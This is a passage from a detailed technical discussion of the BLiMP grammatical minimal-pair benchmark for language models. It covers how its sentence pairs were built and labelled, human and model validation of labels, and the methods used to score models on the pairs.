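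| Noun | Regular | No | that grocery store | that grocery stores |
| Determiner | Regular | No | those horses | that horses |
| Noun | Irregular | No | this mouse | this mice |
| Determiner | Irregular | No | those oases | that oases |
| Noun | Regular | Yes | those lucky guys | those lucky guy |
| Determiner | Regular | Yes | these gray books | this gray books |
| Noun | Irregular | Yes | this upset child | this upset children |
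| Determiner | Irregular | Yes | that purple octopus | those purple octopus |

Each choice tests for a different shortcut. If only the determiner changes, a model can't succeed just by preferring the more common noun. A model that has only learned that plurals end in *s* should have trouble with "mice". The adjective separates the determiner from the noun. The simplest model that Warstadt and colleagues tested predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from a large corpus. It did 35 percentage points worse with the adjective, because it had seen "that man" far more often than "that nice man". The neural models did only three to five points worse.

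The average over all eight paradigms is therefore more informative than any one of them, but it can hide a failure. A model could do very well on six paradigms and poorly on the other two and still have a respectable score for determiner-noun agreement.

### Repeated words and structures

BLiMP's vocabulary of 3,000 items is large for a generated dataset, but its 67,000 pairs reuse the same words often. Even if each pair used only five different items, the average item would appear in more than 100 pairs. Warstadt and colleagues assume that 1,000 pairs per paradigm are enough to limit random noise. If the pairs were independent, a model that is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on each paradigm. But they are not fully independent, because a model that has learned something odd about one verb may make the same mistake whenever the script picks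 that verb. The real uncertainty is probably greater, at least for conclusions about English beyond this vocabulary.

The vocabulary also limits BLiMP's use for studying rare words. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a rare-word benchmark, sorted BLiMP's pairs by how common the differing word was in two training corpora and concluded that BLiMP is not suitable for this purpose.

Some evidence suggests that the repetition has a measurable but limited effect. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for a difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the internal states of 25 models. They fitted a simple classifier to the sentences of one BLiMP paradigm and tested it on another, repeating this for every combination of 40 paradigms. The classifiers tended to be more accurate when the two paradigms shared more words or had sentences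 of similar length, but accuracy was still well above chance after they accounted for these similarities.

Repeated structure may be a more serious problem. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) notes that all the sentences from one template have essentially the same structure. In the paradigms on anaphor agreement, for instance, only one noun comes before the reflexive, so a model never has to work out which noun "herself" refers to. The researchers wrote a simple rule for each paradigm, such as checking for a particular word or for the word in a particular position. The rules used no grammatical structure, yet they picked the right sentence 84% of the time on average, and in 14 paradigms they were always right. Many of the templates therefore don't rule out such shortcuts, but the researchers had studied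 the templates when they wrote the rules, so the results don't show that language models use the same ones.

### Are both sentences equally implausible?

The labels prevent many absurd sentences, but not all. Warstadt and colleagues give the example "Sam ran around some glaciers", which is grammatical and physically possible, but which hardly anyone would have occasion to say. They argue that the unacceptable sentence in such a pair is just as implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammatical contrast.

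Hu and colleagues later made this reasoning precise by arguing that the probability of a shared message cancels out. If an odd message makes both sentences less probable, the probabilities of the two sentences should be correlated across pairs. They tested this on BLiMP and four other collections in English and Chinese and found a strong correlation, which was generally weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning. These results support the reply for pairs such as "store" and "stores", where one sentence is plainly a faulty version of the other.

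It is less convincing for argument structure. All nine of those paradigms replace one noun or verb with another, as in these pairs:

> Danielle visited Irene.
> \*The eye visited Irene.

> Some glaciers are vaporizing.
> \*Some glaciers are scaring.

An eye visiting someone is much less plausible than Danielle doing so, and that is why the sentence is bad. A model could therefore pass because it has learned that eyes don't visit people, without having learned anything a linguist would call grammar. CoLA leaves out sentences that are odd only because of how the world works. BLiMP treats the requirement for an animate subject as part of a verb's argument structure, which is defensible, but it means these pairs don't separate plausibility from grammar. The unacceptable sentence in the first pair also has an extra word, so the length rule does not seem to hold perfectly.

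In the second pair, "vaporizing" and "scaring" differ in how common they are and how often they appear near words like "glaciers". Such differences can greatly affect a model's score. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested language models on pairs in which one sentence described a possible event and the other an impossible one. The models did better when the word that made the event possible was more common, and worse when the word that made it impossible was more common. Those pairs didn't test grammar, but the same thing could happen whenever a BLiMP pair swaps one verb for another. The five paradigms on control and raising also swap words, such as "fun" and "unlikely", so the problem could affect 14 of the 67 paradigms. It could make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on which word is more common.

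Vázquez Martínez and colleagues raise a different objection. Even if the two sentences are equally implausible, their strangeness might interact with the grammatical contrast and make the error harder to detect. They cite work by Jon Sprouse and colleagues suggesting that implausibility can affect people's judgments even in a forced choice between two sentences. If people have this difficulty, models might too. In that case the reply would not help, because it assumes that an error lowers the probability of a strange sentence as much as that of an ordinary one.

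The available evidence suggests that implausible wording lowers models' accuracy, but only slightly. In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues found that recurrent neural networks could predict whether a verb should be singular or plural even in nonsensical sentences, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) recounts. McCoy and Griffiths used SCaMP, a collection with one set of plausible sentence pairs and one set of implausible ones. When pairs that tested recursion were excluded, their standard network was right on 73.2% of the plausible pairs and 71.2% of the implausible ones. A second network, first trained on artificial languages, scored 73.3% and 72.1%. With the same collection, Li and Kim found that implausible wording lowered their classifiers' accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

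Warstadt and colleagues made a less direct comparison in BLiMP, checking whether accuracy depended on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a sentence, adjusted for length. The relationship was much weaker for GPT-2 than for the other models, so GPT-2 probably handled unlikely scenarios better. But unusual grammar and rare words also raise perplexity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of implausibility.

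An effect of one or two points is too small to explain the main pattern in BLiMP's results, where GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 71% on islands to almost 100% on anaphor agreement. It could matter more when two models have nearly the same score, or in a paradigm where the script produced unusually strange sentences, and the averages from SCaMP can't rule that out.

Some newer benchmarks avoid generated sentences. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) introduces a Romanian collection with about ten handwritten pairs per construction. It reports that the Russian benchmark and one of the Chinese ones change sentences from existing corpora, while the Irish one has handwritten pairs. *TatBLiMP* (2026), for Tatar, starts from a real or carefully composed sentence and changes a single morpheme, such as a case ending. The changed word must always be a real form that is wrong only in that context. The wrong form may still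 be much more common than the right one, so *TatBLiMP* goes too far when it concludes that a model that fails a pair must have failed on grammar and not because the words were rare.

Real sentences also cause problems. *RuBLiMP* (2024), the Russian benchmark, acknowledges that web page fragments and errors by the software that analyses the sentences can produce implausible pairs. A model may also have seen a corpus sentence during training, which would make the acceptable version more probable for reasons unrelated to grammar. *RuBLiMP* uses a statistical test to remove such sentences, but the test can miss some. Newly generated sentences largely avoid this problem, though BLiMP has been public for years, so a recent model may well have seen its pairs.

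## How the labels are checked, by people and by language models

Each label in BLiMP is a linguist's prediction of which sentence in a pair speakers will prefer. The linguist made one prediction per template, and a script applied it to all 1,000 of the template's pairs. To find out whether speakers agreed, Warstadt and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for short online tasks. Language models could now check the labels for much less money, but a study from November 2026 found that using them this way can make a benchmark easier for the models it is supposed to test.

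### BLiMP's human check

The workers who checked BLiMP's labels had to be in the United States and describe themselves as native speakers of English. For each pair, they had to choose the more acceptable sentence. Twenty people judged each of five pairs from each of the 67 paradigms, which gave 6,700 judgments. A paradigm stayed in BLiMP if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs. Warstadt and colleagues dropped two further paradigms that failed this test.

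In the 67 remaining paradigms, the majority vote matched the label on 323 of the 335 sampled pairs (96.4%). The 12 mismatches were each in a different paradigm, because any paradigm with two or more was excluded. If the sample is representative, most speakers would disagree with about 2,400 of BLiMP's 67,000 labels. Because so few pairs were checked, the true number could be half that or nearly twice as many.

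Five pairs are also a small sample of any one paradigm. If most speakers would reject 20% of a paradigm's labels, a random five would include at most one of those labels about 74% of the time, so the paradigm would probably pass. Even with 40% bad labels, it would pass about one time in three. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that every paradigm is clean, though the check can catch a template that is badly wrong.

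### Majority vote and individual agreement

Individual judgments matched the labels less often, 88.6% of the time. The majority figure is higher because a pair counts as agreement whether 11 of 20 people choose the intended sentence or all 20 do.

Some of the dissent is probably carelessness, but carelessness alone can't explain the 12 failed labels. If each person had the same 11.4% chance of a slip on every pair, a majority of 20 would almost never be wrong. People must have disagreed much more about some pairs than others. The lowest individual agreement, 61%, was in an island paradigm with pairs like this:

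> Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed.
> \*Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain.

This paradigm passed the majority test, but the "good" sentence seems to have an error, because "touring Spain" is singular and should take "has". If many of the sampled pairs had similar errors, that would help explain why nearly four in ten judgments disagreed with the label.

Warstadt and colleagues compare models with the individual figure, which they call a conservative measure of human agreement. It is also the fairer comparison, because a model gives one answer per pair, as a person does, while a majority vote pools 20 people's answers and cancels out individual mistakes. The individual figure is also more precise for single paradigms. With five pairs, a paradigm can score only 80% or 100% by majority vote, while the individual figure is based on about 100 judgments.

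The choice makes a large difference. GPT-2's 81.5% is 7 points below the individual figure and 15 below the majority figure. The human baseline also varies with the phenomenon, from 83.9% on control and raising to 97.5% on anaphor agreement, so a model that scores 85% has matched people on the first and is well behind them on the second. (The journal version of the paper misreported some results, and Warstadt and colleagues issued corrected figures in August 2021.)

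### Why speakers reject some labels

A label can follow a well-established rule and still fail with speakers. One of the BLiMP pairs that people judged is

> James is pleasant to flee from.
> \*James is apt to flee from.

In the first sentence, James is the person someone flees from. In the second, James does the fleeing, and "from" has no object. Only half of the judges chose the first, probably because fleeing from someone is rarely pleasant. They had to choose between a grammatical sentence that makes little sense and an ungrammatical one that almost makes sense. Implausible wording can interfere with a grammatical contrast, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues feared.

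A forced choice also records only which sentence was chosen, not how acceptable each one is. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues therefore prefer sentences that people have rated one at a time. The table gives two pairs from such a collection, which takes its examples from a linguistics journal. The scores are in standard deviations from the average rating.

| Sentence marked acceptable | Score | Sentence marked unacceptable | Score |
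|---|---|---|---|
| John tried to win. | 1.45 | John tried himself to win. | −0.87 |
| Sarah counted the change accurately. | 1.23 | Sarah accurately counted the change. | 1.21 |

People found both sentences about Sarah equally good, even though the published label marks only one as acceptable. A benchmark that stored only the labels would not distinguish between the two pairs.

Even when a large majority of speakers prefer one sentence in a pair, the other may still be acceptable. *BLiMP-RO*, the Romanian benchmark, includes 20 test items in which both sentences are grammatical and one is merely more natural. Between 50 and 56 native speakers judged each item, and they chose the intended sentence 97.1% of the time on these 20, compared with 96% on the ordinary items. A forced choice shows only which sentence people prefer, so researchers have to ask for ratings to learn whether people find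 the other one unacceptable. *BLiMP-NL*, the Dutch benchmark, collected such ratings.

Dialect is another source of disagreement. BLiMP follows mainstream American English, so it would mark "Suzy don't lie" as unacceptable, although some speakers accept it. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that BLiMP could penalize a model for learning a different dialect. BLiMP also marks "Mary hugged themselves" as unacceptable, but speakers differ on singular "themselves".

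*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) re-examined another set of English sentences, where people also disagreed over "themselves". One group of participants rejected the sentences with singular "themselves", which are labelled ungrammatical, and another group accepted them. In addition, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", also labelled ungrammatical. An earlier paper had attributed such answers to human error, but Hu and colleagues argue that they reflect real differences between speakers. This seems right for "themselves", because random slips would not divide people into two consistent groups.

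QFrBLiMP takes its labels from the same official guide as QFrCoLA, so speakers may have further reasons to disagree with them. Twelve native speakers of Quebec French judged every pair. On average, 86% of their votes matched the majority verdict for the pair, but the share ranged from 96% on the verb endings *-é* and *-er* to 70% on prepositions left without an object. Beauchemin and colleagues caution that the pairs on English loanwords often concern style and register more than grammar.

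### Language models as validators

Human judgments cost money, and for some languages enough judges are hard to find. Language models seem like a good substitute because they tend to agree with linguists. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) tested an early version of ChatGPT on 148 contrasts from a leading linguistics journal. ChatGPT agreed with the linguists on 73% to 95% of them, depending on the task and the statistical test. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the intended labels more often than people did.

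A validator has to find the labels that speakers reject, and a model that nearly always agrees with linguists may be bad at this. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu tested this on collections that include every individual human judgment. They used 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 judges each and 1,693 QFrBLiMP pairs with 12 judges each, and later repeated the work in Dutch.

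A label counted as unsupported if half or fewer of the judges chose the intended sentence. This happened for 19 BLiMP pairs (5.5%) and 112 QFrBLiMP pairs (6.6%). The BLiMP number is higher than the 12 failures in the original check, probably because it includes ties and because the released file has 70 paradigm labels instead of 67. An unsupported label may still be correct, since the judges' dialect or the task itself may explain the result.

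The validators were Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each checked every pair in two ways:

- **Forced choice.** The model sees both sentences and picks one. It flags the pair if it picks the unintended sentence.
- **Rating.** The model rates each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing its partner. It flags the pair unless the intended sentence gets the higher rating.

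A seventh validator combined the three forced-choice answers by majority vote.

For comparison, Tang and Qu made panels of one, three and five human judges. They shuffled the judges 1,000 times, each time filling the panels from the top of the list and scoring the panels and the models against the remaining judges. In the table, recall is the share of unsupported labels that a validator flagged, precision is the share of its flags that were correct, and agreement is how often it chose the same sentence as the majority of the remaining judges.

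| Validator | BLiMP recall | BLiMP precision | BLiMP agreement | QFrBLiMP recall | QFrBLiMP precision | QFrBLiMP agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human judge | 47% | 16% | 86.9% | 50% | 22% | 86.2% |
| Three human judges | 46% | 26% | 91.9% | 50% | 35% | 91.3% |
| Five human judges | 44% | 32% | 93.4% | 49% | 43% | 92.9% |
| Models, forced choice | 9–20% | 21–36% | 93.7–95.3% | 38–46% | 28–33% | 90.3–91.4% |
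| Models, rating | 38–52% | 9–19% | 81.2–90.1% | 68–75% | 14–18% | 73.5–79.0% |
| Vote of three models | 11% | 29% | 94.9% | 39% | 34% | 91.7% |

On BLiMP, the forced-choice models matched the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single person found 47%. The high agreement means very little because 94.5% of the labels had support, so a validator that approved every pair would match people's judgments about 94.5% of the time without finding any unsupported labels.

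With ratings, the models' recall matched or exceeded the human level, but they also raised many false alarms. On Quebec French, more than four out of five flags were wrong. A single human judge also validates poorly, with a precision of only 16% on BLiMP, but adding more judges removes false alarms while recall stays about the same. Tang and Qu also tried showing the models the intended label and asking whether most native speakers would agree with it. At best, this worked about as well as one human judge.

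Tang and Qu compared the validators by F1 score. On BLiMP, the best model was Gemini with ratings, which scored 0.254, compared with 0.239 for one judge and 0.331 for three. This is weak evidence because there were only 19 unsupported labels. The 95% interval for the gap between Gemini and three judges runs from 0.304 in the judges' favour to 0.150 in Gemini's. Under rules set in advance, Tang and Qu counted the result as only a "weak pass" for their hypothesis that the models would do worse than three people.

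### What happens when a model filters the benchmark

If a validator's mistakes were random, deleting the pairs it flagged would remove good pairs but would not favour any model. To check this, Tang and Qu tested ten open language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the BLiMP and QFrBLiMP pairs. They chose Gemini's ratings as the main filter before scoring any of the models. They then looked only at pairs whose labels most people supported, so any pair the filter flagged was a false alarm.

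The tested models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the flagged pairs than on the others, with a 95% interval from 15.8 to 22.1. All ten models did worse on the flagged pairs, whichever of the seven validators did the flagging. Quebec French supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs, so the combined figure mostly reflects Quebec French. On BLiMP alone the gap was 15.7 points, but this is based on 23 pairs and the interval runs from 2.7 to 28.9.

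One of the flagged French pairs shows how this can happen. In the intended sentence, "copinages", meaning plugs in the sense of favourable mentions, took up half of a programme. The other sentence replaces "copinages" with the English word "plugs". Eleven of the twelve judges chose "copinages", but six of the seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models gave "copinages" the higher probability. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models have learned from similar text and so treat the same sentences as unnatural. When the intended sentence is one of these, the validator flags the pair and the tested model fails it, so deleting the pair removes a question from the test because models get it wrong.

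A benchmark also departs from speakers' judgments when validators miss a pair that speakers disagree on. No validator flagged the pair about fleeing from James, so a filtered BLiMP would still mark a model wrong for a choice that half of the judges made.

Deleting every pair the main filter flagged raised the ten models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. Part of that rise is legitimate, because a benchmark should drop pairs whose labels speakers reject.

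| Collection | No filter | Without pairs that people rejected | Without pairs that Gemini flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP sample | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| QFrBLiMP | 81.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

On Quebec French, human filtering raised scores by 2.5 points and Gemini's filtering raised them by 5.9. Gemini's filter removed 426 pairs, but only 85 of them had unsupported labels. The rest were good pairs, more than a fifth of all the good pairs in the set. The filter also kept 27 pairs that people had rejected. On BLiMP, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, both methods gave the same average score, so only the French data support the claim that a model's filter inflates scores more than a human one.

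At most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places in the rankings between the unfiltered and filtered versions. Nearly all the models had trouble with the flagged sentence pairs, so deleting them raised nearly all the scores. Filtering therefore makes little difference to which model looks better, but it makes models look closer to human speakers than they are.

### How far the finding goes

Pairs that human judges flag are also harder for the tested models. The models scored 13.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a single judge and 21.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a majority of three. Every model validator produced a larger gap than the single judge did. Compared with the three-judge majority, the forced-choice validators produced larger gaps and the rating validators produced about the same. Much of the 18.9-point gap would therefore also appear with a human filter, though a panel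 of three people flags far fewer good pairs than Gemini's ratings did, about 6% against 19%.

The Dutch replication used 756 pairs from BLiMP-NL, and Tang and Qu fixed every prompt and criterion before they saw any output. The models scored 13.4 points lower on the good pairs that Gemini flagged, and filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. All seven validators again had larger gaps than a single human rater, but only one of the differences was statistically clear, and human and model filtering gave the same average score.

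The French judges may have relied on more than what sounded natural to them. They were university students who had to choose the well-written sentence, and Beauchemin and colleagues gave them feedback on practice pairs and told them which phenomena to be careful about. A preference for "copinages" over "plugs" may partly reflect what Quebec schools teach. If so, some of the hard pairs that Gemini flagged test knowledge of the official standard more than of grammar as speakers use it. This objection doesn't apply to the BLiMP and Dutch results, which are smaller but point the same way.

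All of this evidence is correlational. The validators' flags and the tested models' errors fall on the same pairs, but Tang and Qu did not test why. Similar training text is a plausible cause, and rare words may contribute. Tang and Qu also did not test any model above 9 billion parameters. The strongest current models might get many of the flagged pairs right, which would shrink the gap.

Tang and Qu recommend sending the pairs that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them. They also recommend using several judges, because a panel of three had a higher F1 than every model validator on both BLiMP and QFrBLiMP. They ask benchmark builders to release individual judgments. Warstadt and colleagues released theirs for BLiMP, which made this comparison possible years later.

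*BLiMP-RO* instead used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to generate 6,000 extra Romanian pairs, and two or three people checked each one, keeping 5,942. Speakers decided the labels, although the model chose the sentences. Four pretrained models scored 3 to 9 points higher on these pairs than on the handwritten ones, while small models trained from scratch mostly scored slightly lower. This may be because the model that wrote the pairs and the models tested on them share preferences, or just because the generated pairs differ from the handwritten ones in vocabulary or structure.

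## How a language model is scored on a pair

To score a model on a pair, testers can compare the whole sentences or only the word that makes one of them unacceptable. They can use the model's probabilities or ask it which sentence is better. These methods often give similar overall scores but can give different results for a particular pair or area of grammar.

### The full-sentence method

BLiMP's main results come from the full-sentence method, which adds up the logarithms of each sentence's token probabilities. The model passes if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. The table shows the calculation for "The cat eats mice" and "The cat eat mice", using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

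| Token | Probability in the acceptable sentence | Logarithm | Probability in the unacceptable sentence | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| cat | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| eats / eat | 0.004 | −5.52 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| mice | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| Total | | −18.64 | | −20.32 |

The acceptable sentence has the higher total (the one closer to zero), so the model passes. The difference of about 1.7 means the acceptable sentence is about five times as probable. "The" and "cat" have no effect on the difference because both sentences begin with them. "Mice" is slightly more probable in the unacceptable sentence, but not by enough to change the result.

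Some models fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so they need a different sentence score. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities that Google's Flan-T5 models gave the hidden words.

The method records only which sentence has the higher total probability. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 makes "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". GPT-2 passes this pair, and would also pass if the ratio were 1.01 or a million. Warstadt and colleagues checked whether a model was more likely to be right when the difference was larger. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with the difference only for GPT-2, so a large difference was a less reliable sign of a correct answer in the other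 models.

### Comparing the models' predictions at one word

"The cat eats mice" and "The cat eat mice" are the same until the verb, which determines whether each sentence is acceptable. The one-prefix method compares only the probabilities of "eats" and "eat" after "The cat", so "mice" doesn't affect the result.

If the sentences differ before the word being compared, testers can use the two-prefix method. "The cat eats mice" and "The cats eats mice" have the same verb but different subjects, so the tester compares the probability of "eats" after "The cat" with its probability after "The cats". This comparison leaves out the probabilities of "cat" and "cats", which affect the full-sentence score.

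Both prefix methods need a critical word at which the sentence becomes clearly acceptable or unacceptable, and many BLiMP pairs have no such word. "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" first differs from its partner, "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?", at the word "cure". But "Who will Elizabeth cure" is still an acceptable question, and the sentence becomes unacceptable only after that word.

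The full-sentence method also counts the words after the critical word, which can change the result. Warstadt and colleagues give the example "The cats are numerous". Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.004 and "are" 0.002. The model fails the one-prefix test because it gives the wrong verb a higher probability. But "numerous" normally follows "are" rather than "is", so the model might give it a probability of 0.0003 after "The cats are" and 0.00002 after "The cats is". Multiplying each verb's probability by that of "numerous" makes the correct sentence 7.5 times as probable as the incorrect one, so the model passes the full-sentence test. It may have learned only that "are" and "numerous" go together, without learning that the verb must agree with "cats".

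A model can also fail a pair when it gives the correct verb the higher probability. If it gives "are" three times the probability of "is", it will still fail if the rest of the sentence is more than three times as probable after "is".

Some BLiMP paradigms work with more than one method, so Warstadt and colleagues could compare the methods. Averaged over many paradigms, the results were similar. However, Transformer-XL, a neural model trained on Wikipedia, did much worse with the full-sentence method on binding, determiner-noun agreement and subject-verb agreement, apparently because the ends of the sentences often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2, by contrast, did better on binding with the full-sentence method.

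Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the full-sentence method is good enough for a sufficiently varied set of paradigms, and it lets BLiMP include paradigms that neither prefix method can handle. Using it is reasonable for an overall score, but the choice of method can change the conclusion about a single phenomenon, as it does for Transformer-XL on agreement.

### Length, word frequency and plausibility

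Pairing is meant to cancel the effects of length, word frequency and plausibility on a sentence's probability. The words before the first difference cancel exactly, because the model gives them the same probabilities in both sentences. The words after it cancel only roughly, as "numerous" shows.

Length can still differ within a pair because models process text as tokens and often split a rare word into several. Some testers therefore divide the total by the number of tokens. This can reverse the result. If one sentence has a total of −30 over six tokens and the other has −32 over seven, the first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average (about −4.6 compared with −5.0).

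A further correction takes account of word frequency. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) is

> SLOR = [log P(sentence) − sum of log P(each token on its own)] / number of tokens

The probability of a token on its own is its relative frequency in a large sample of text. A rare word lowers both terms in the brackets, so its rarity alone doesn't lower the score. SLOR therefore measures how well the tokens fit their context.

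SLOR and average log-probability separated unpaired good and bad sentences better than the other three scores Hu and colleagues tried, but neither can correct for differences in plausibility.

Pairing doesn't always remove them either. Hu and colleagues give this example of a pair whose messages differ too much:

> Cordelia went to the store herself.
> \*He went to the store herself.

The first sentence is clearly better English, but people say "he" far more often than "Cordelia". A model could give the second sentence a higher probability for that reason, even if it has learned how "herself" works.

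Work on models' internal states also suggests that probability and grammaticality are only loosely related. Wang and colleagues found that their classifier's scores on BLiMP had a rank correlation of only 0.23 to 0.31 with the probabilities of the same sentences across six models. Giving the classifier probability as an additional input did not consistently improve its accuracy, so the models' internal states seem to contain most of what probability can reveal about grammar.

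### Hu and colleagues' theory of string probability

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, the October 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues, explains when comparing probabilities should work. It combines the message and the chance of an error in one formula for the probability of a sentence *s*:

> P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here *m* is a possible message, and *g* is 1 if the speaker follows the rules of grammar and 0 if not. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways the sentence could have come about. "The moon emerge" could be a faulty version of "The moon emerges" or of "The moons emerge", so both messages contribute to its probability.

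For simplicity, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" count as different messages. They also assume that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε, that they are about equally likely whatever the message, and that a speaker could make any of K different errors at each step. A particular error then has a probability of about ε/K, and two particular errors in a row have a probability of about (ε/K)², so the most likely source of a faulty sentence is usually a message whose correct wording is one error away.

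These assumptions lead to a simple condition. The grammatical sentence is more probable if

> P(its message) / P(message of the ungrammatical sentence) > ε / K

Suppose that ε is 1/100 and K is 50 (invented values), so ε/K is 1/5,000. When both sentences express the same message, the ratio on the left is 1, far above 1/5,000, so the grammatical sentence is more probable. The ungrammatical sentence is more probable only if its message is more than 5,000 times as probable as the grammatical sentence's message.

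The theory also helps explain a puzzle that Hu and colleagues raise, which is why the probabilities that language models assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much when the models nearly always write grammatical ones. An ungrammatical version of a common message can be more probable than a grammatical version of a rare one. The model will still usually write the grammatical version of whichever message it expresses.

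Hu and colleagues derived three main predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, as well as on CoLA. They used Llama-3-70B and a small version of GPT-2 for English, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a GPT-2 model for Chinese.

| Prediction | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When one sentence of a pair is improbable, so is the other | Three English and two Chinese collections of pairs | Strong positive correlation |
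| That correlation is weaker when the two sentences are less similar in meaning | The same pairs, in ten groups by similarity | Generally true |
| A larger difference in probability goes with a larger difference in people's ratings | 1,883 English pairs from a linguistics journal and 213 Chinese pairs from a textbook study, before removing the least similar pairs | Positive correlation |
| That correlation is also weaker when the two sentences are less similar in meaning | The same rated pairs | True in English, no clear evidence in Chinese |
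| Probability separates unpaired good and bad sentences poorly | Five English collections | A random good sentence beats a random bad one at most 75% of the time |

They measured similarity in meaning by using a separate model to represent each sentence as a list of numbers and checking how close the two lists were. For the ratings, they removed about a quarter of the pairs because the two sentences' wording differed too much. One published pair matched a sentence about bruised apples with a faulty one about a submarine, though no plausible error would turn the first into the second.

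The first correlation is weak evidence for this theory. The two sentences of a pair share most of their words, so even a model based only on word frequency would probably produce this correlation. The correlation with people's ratings is more informative, because subtracting one sentence's probability from the other's removes much of what the sentences have in common. It suggests that the size of a model's preference contains useful information about acceptability, which a pass-or-fail score discards.

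The assumption that all errors are about equally likely is also doubtful. People often write "The key to the cabinets are on the table" but seldom scramble the words of a short sentence. A model that accurately reflects what people write should therefore penalize the first kind of error less, even if it has learned both rules. Hu and colleagues allow the error rate to vary but assume that it varies much less than the probability of the messages. If that assumption is wrong, a small difference in probability between the two sentences may reflect a common mistake rather than a failure to learn the rule.

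### Asking the model instead

A tester can also prompt a model to say whether a sentence is acceptable. This is similar to how linguists question speakers, and it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Researchers disagree about whether the answers reveal what a model has learned about grammar.

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models whether sentences were grammatically correct. In some tasks the answers were close to chance, and they were also unstable and biased towards "yes". The researchers concluded that the models' knowledge of language has features that human performance lacks.

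In 2024, Hu and colleagues retested the 80 sentences by pairing each with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar and comparing the probabilities the models gave them. The models were now right on all or nearly all the pairs except those with centre embedding, the structure of "The cat that the dog that the man hit chased meowed". People had also done poorly on these sentences, getting 47.1% correct. Larger differences in probability went with more acceptance by people, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

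Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the original comparison. People had pressed one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When four models were given the same instructions as people, the "yes" bias disappeared in three of them. The two oldest models still scored near chance, so the instructions explain only part of the original result.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu et al. had replaced judgments of single sentences with comparisons between two. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models matched people, but it does not show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, because a model can fail a question if it has not learned what "grammatically correct" means. Raphaël Millière likewise concludes in his survey, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), that the negative results need strong qualification.

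Hu and Levy had already tested both methods on the same material, using 390 pairs from BLiMP and 345 from another English collection, SyntaxGym. They compared the probabilities of pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also tried three ways of wording the question, both for single sentences and for pairs. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Models that scored above chance did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. The less a task and its wording resembled ordinary word prediction, the less closely the answers followed the probabilities.

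The six models in that study are now old, and some newer ones do better when prompted than when scored by probability. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. The test used 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from a linguistics journal, with eight differently worded questions. Every model was above chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by probability, while the larger ones did better when prompted.

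Yet the two methods often succeeded on different pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that only about a third of the pairs one method got wrong were also wrong under the other. Methods with similar overall scores can therefore differ considerably on which sentences a model handles correctly.

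Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers directly reflect its own probabilities. If so, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one with the same design and training but a different random starting point. The researchers found no such advantage. The answers are accurate, so they contain information about grammar, but they don't directly reflect the preferences that a probability test measures. Scores from prompting and scores from probabilities should therefore be labeled differently, even when both use BLiMP.

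### How the average affects the score

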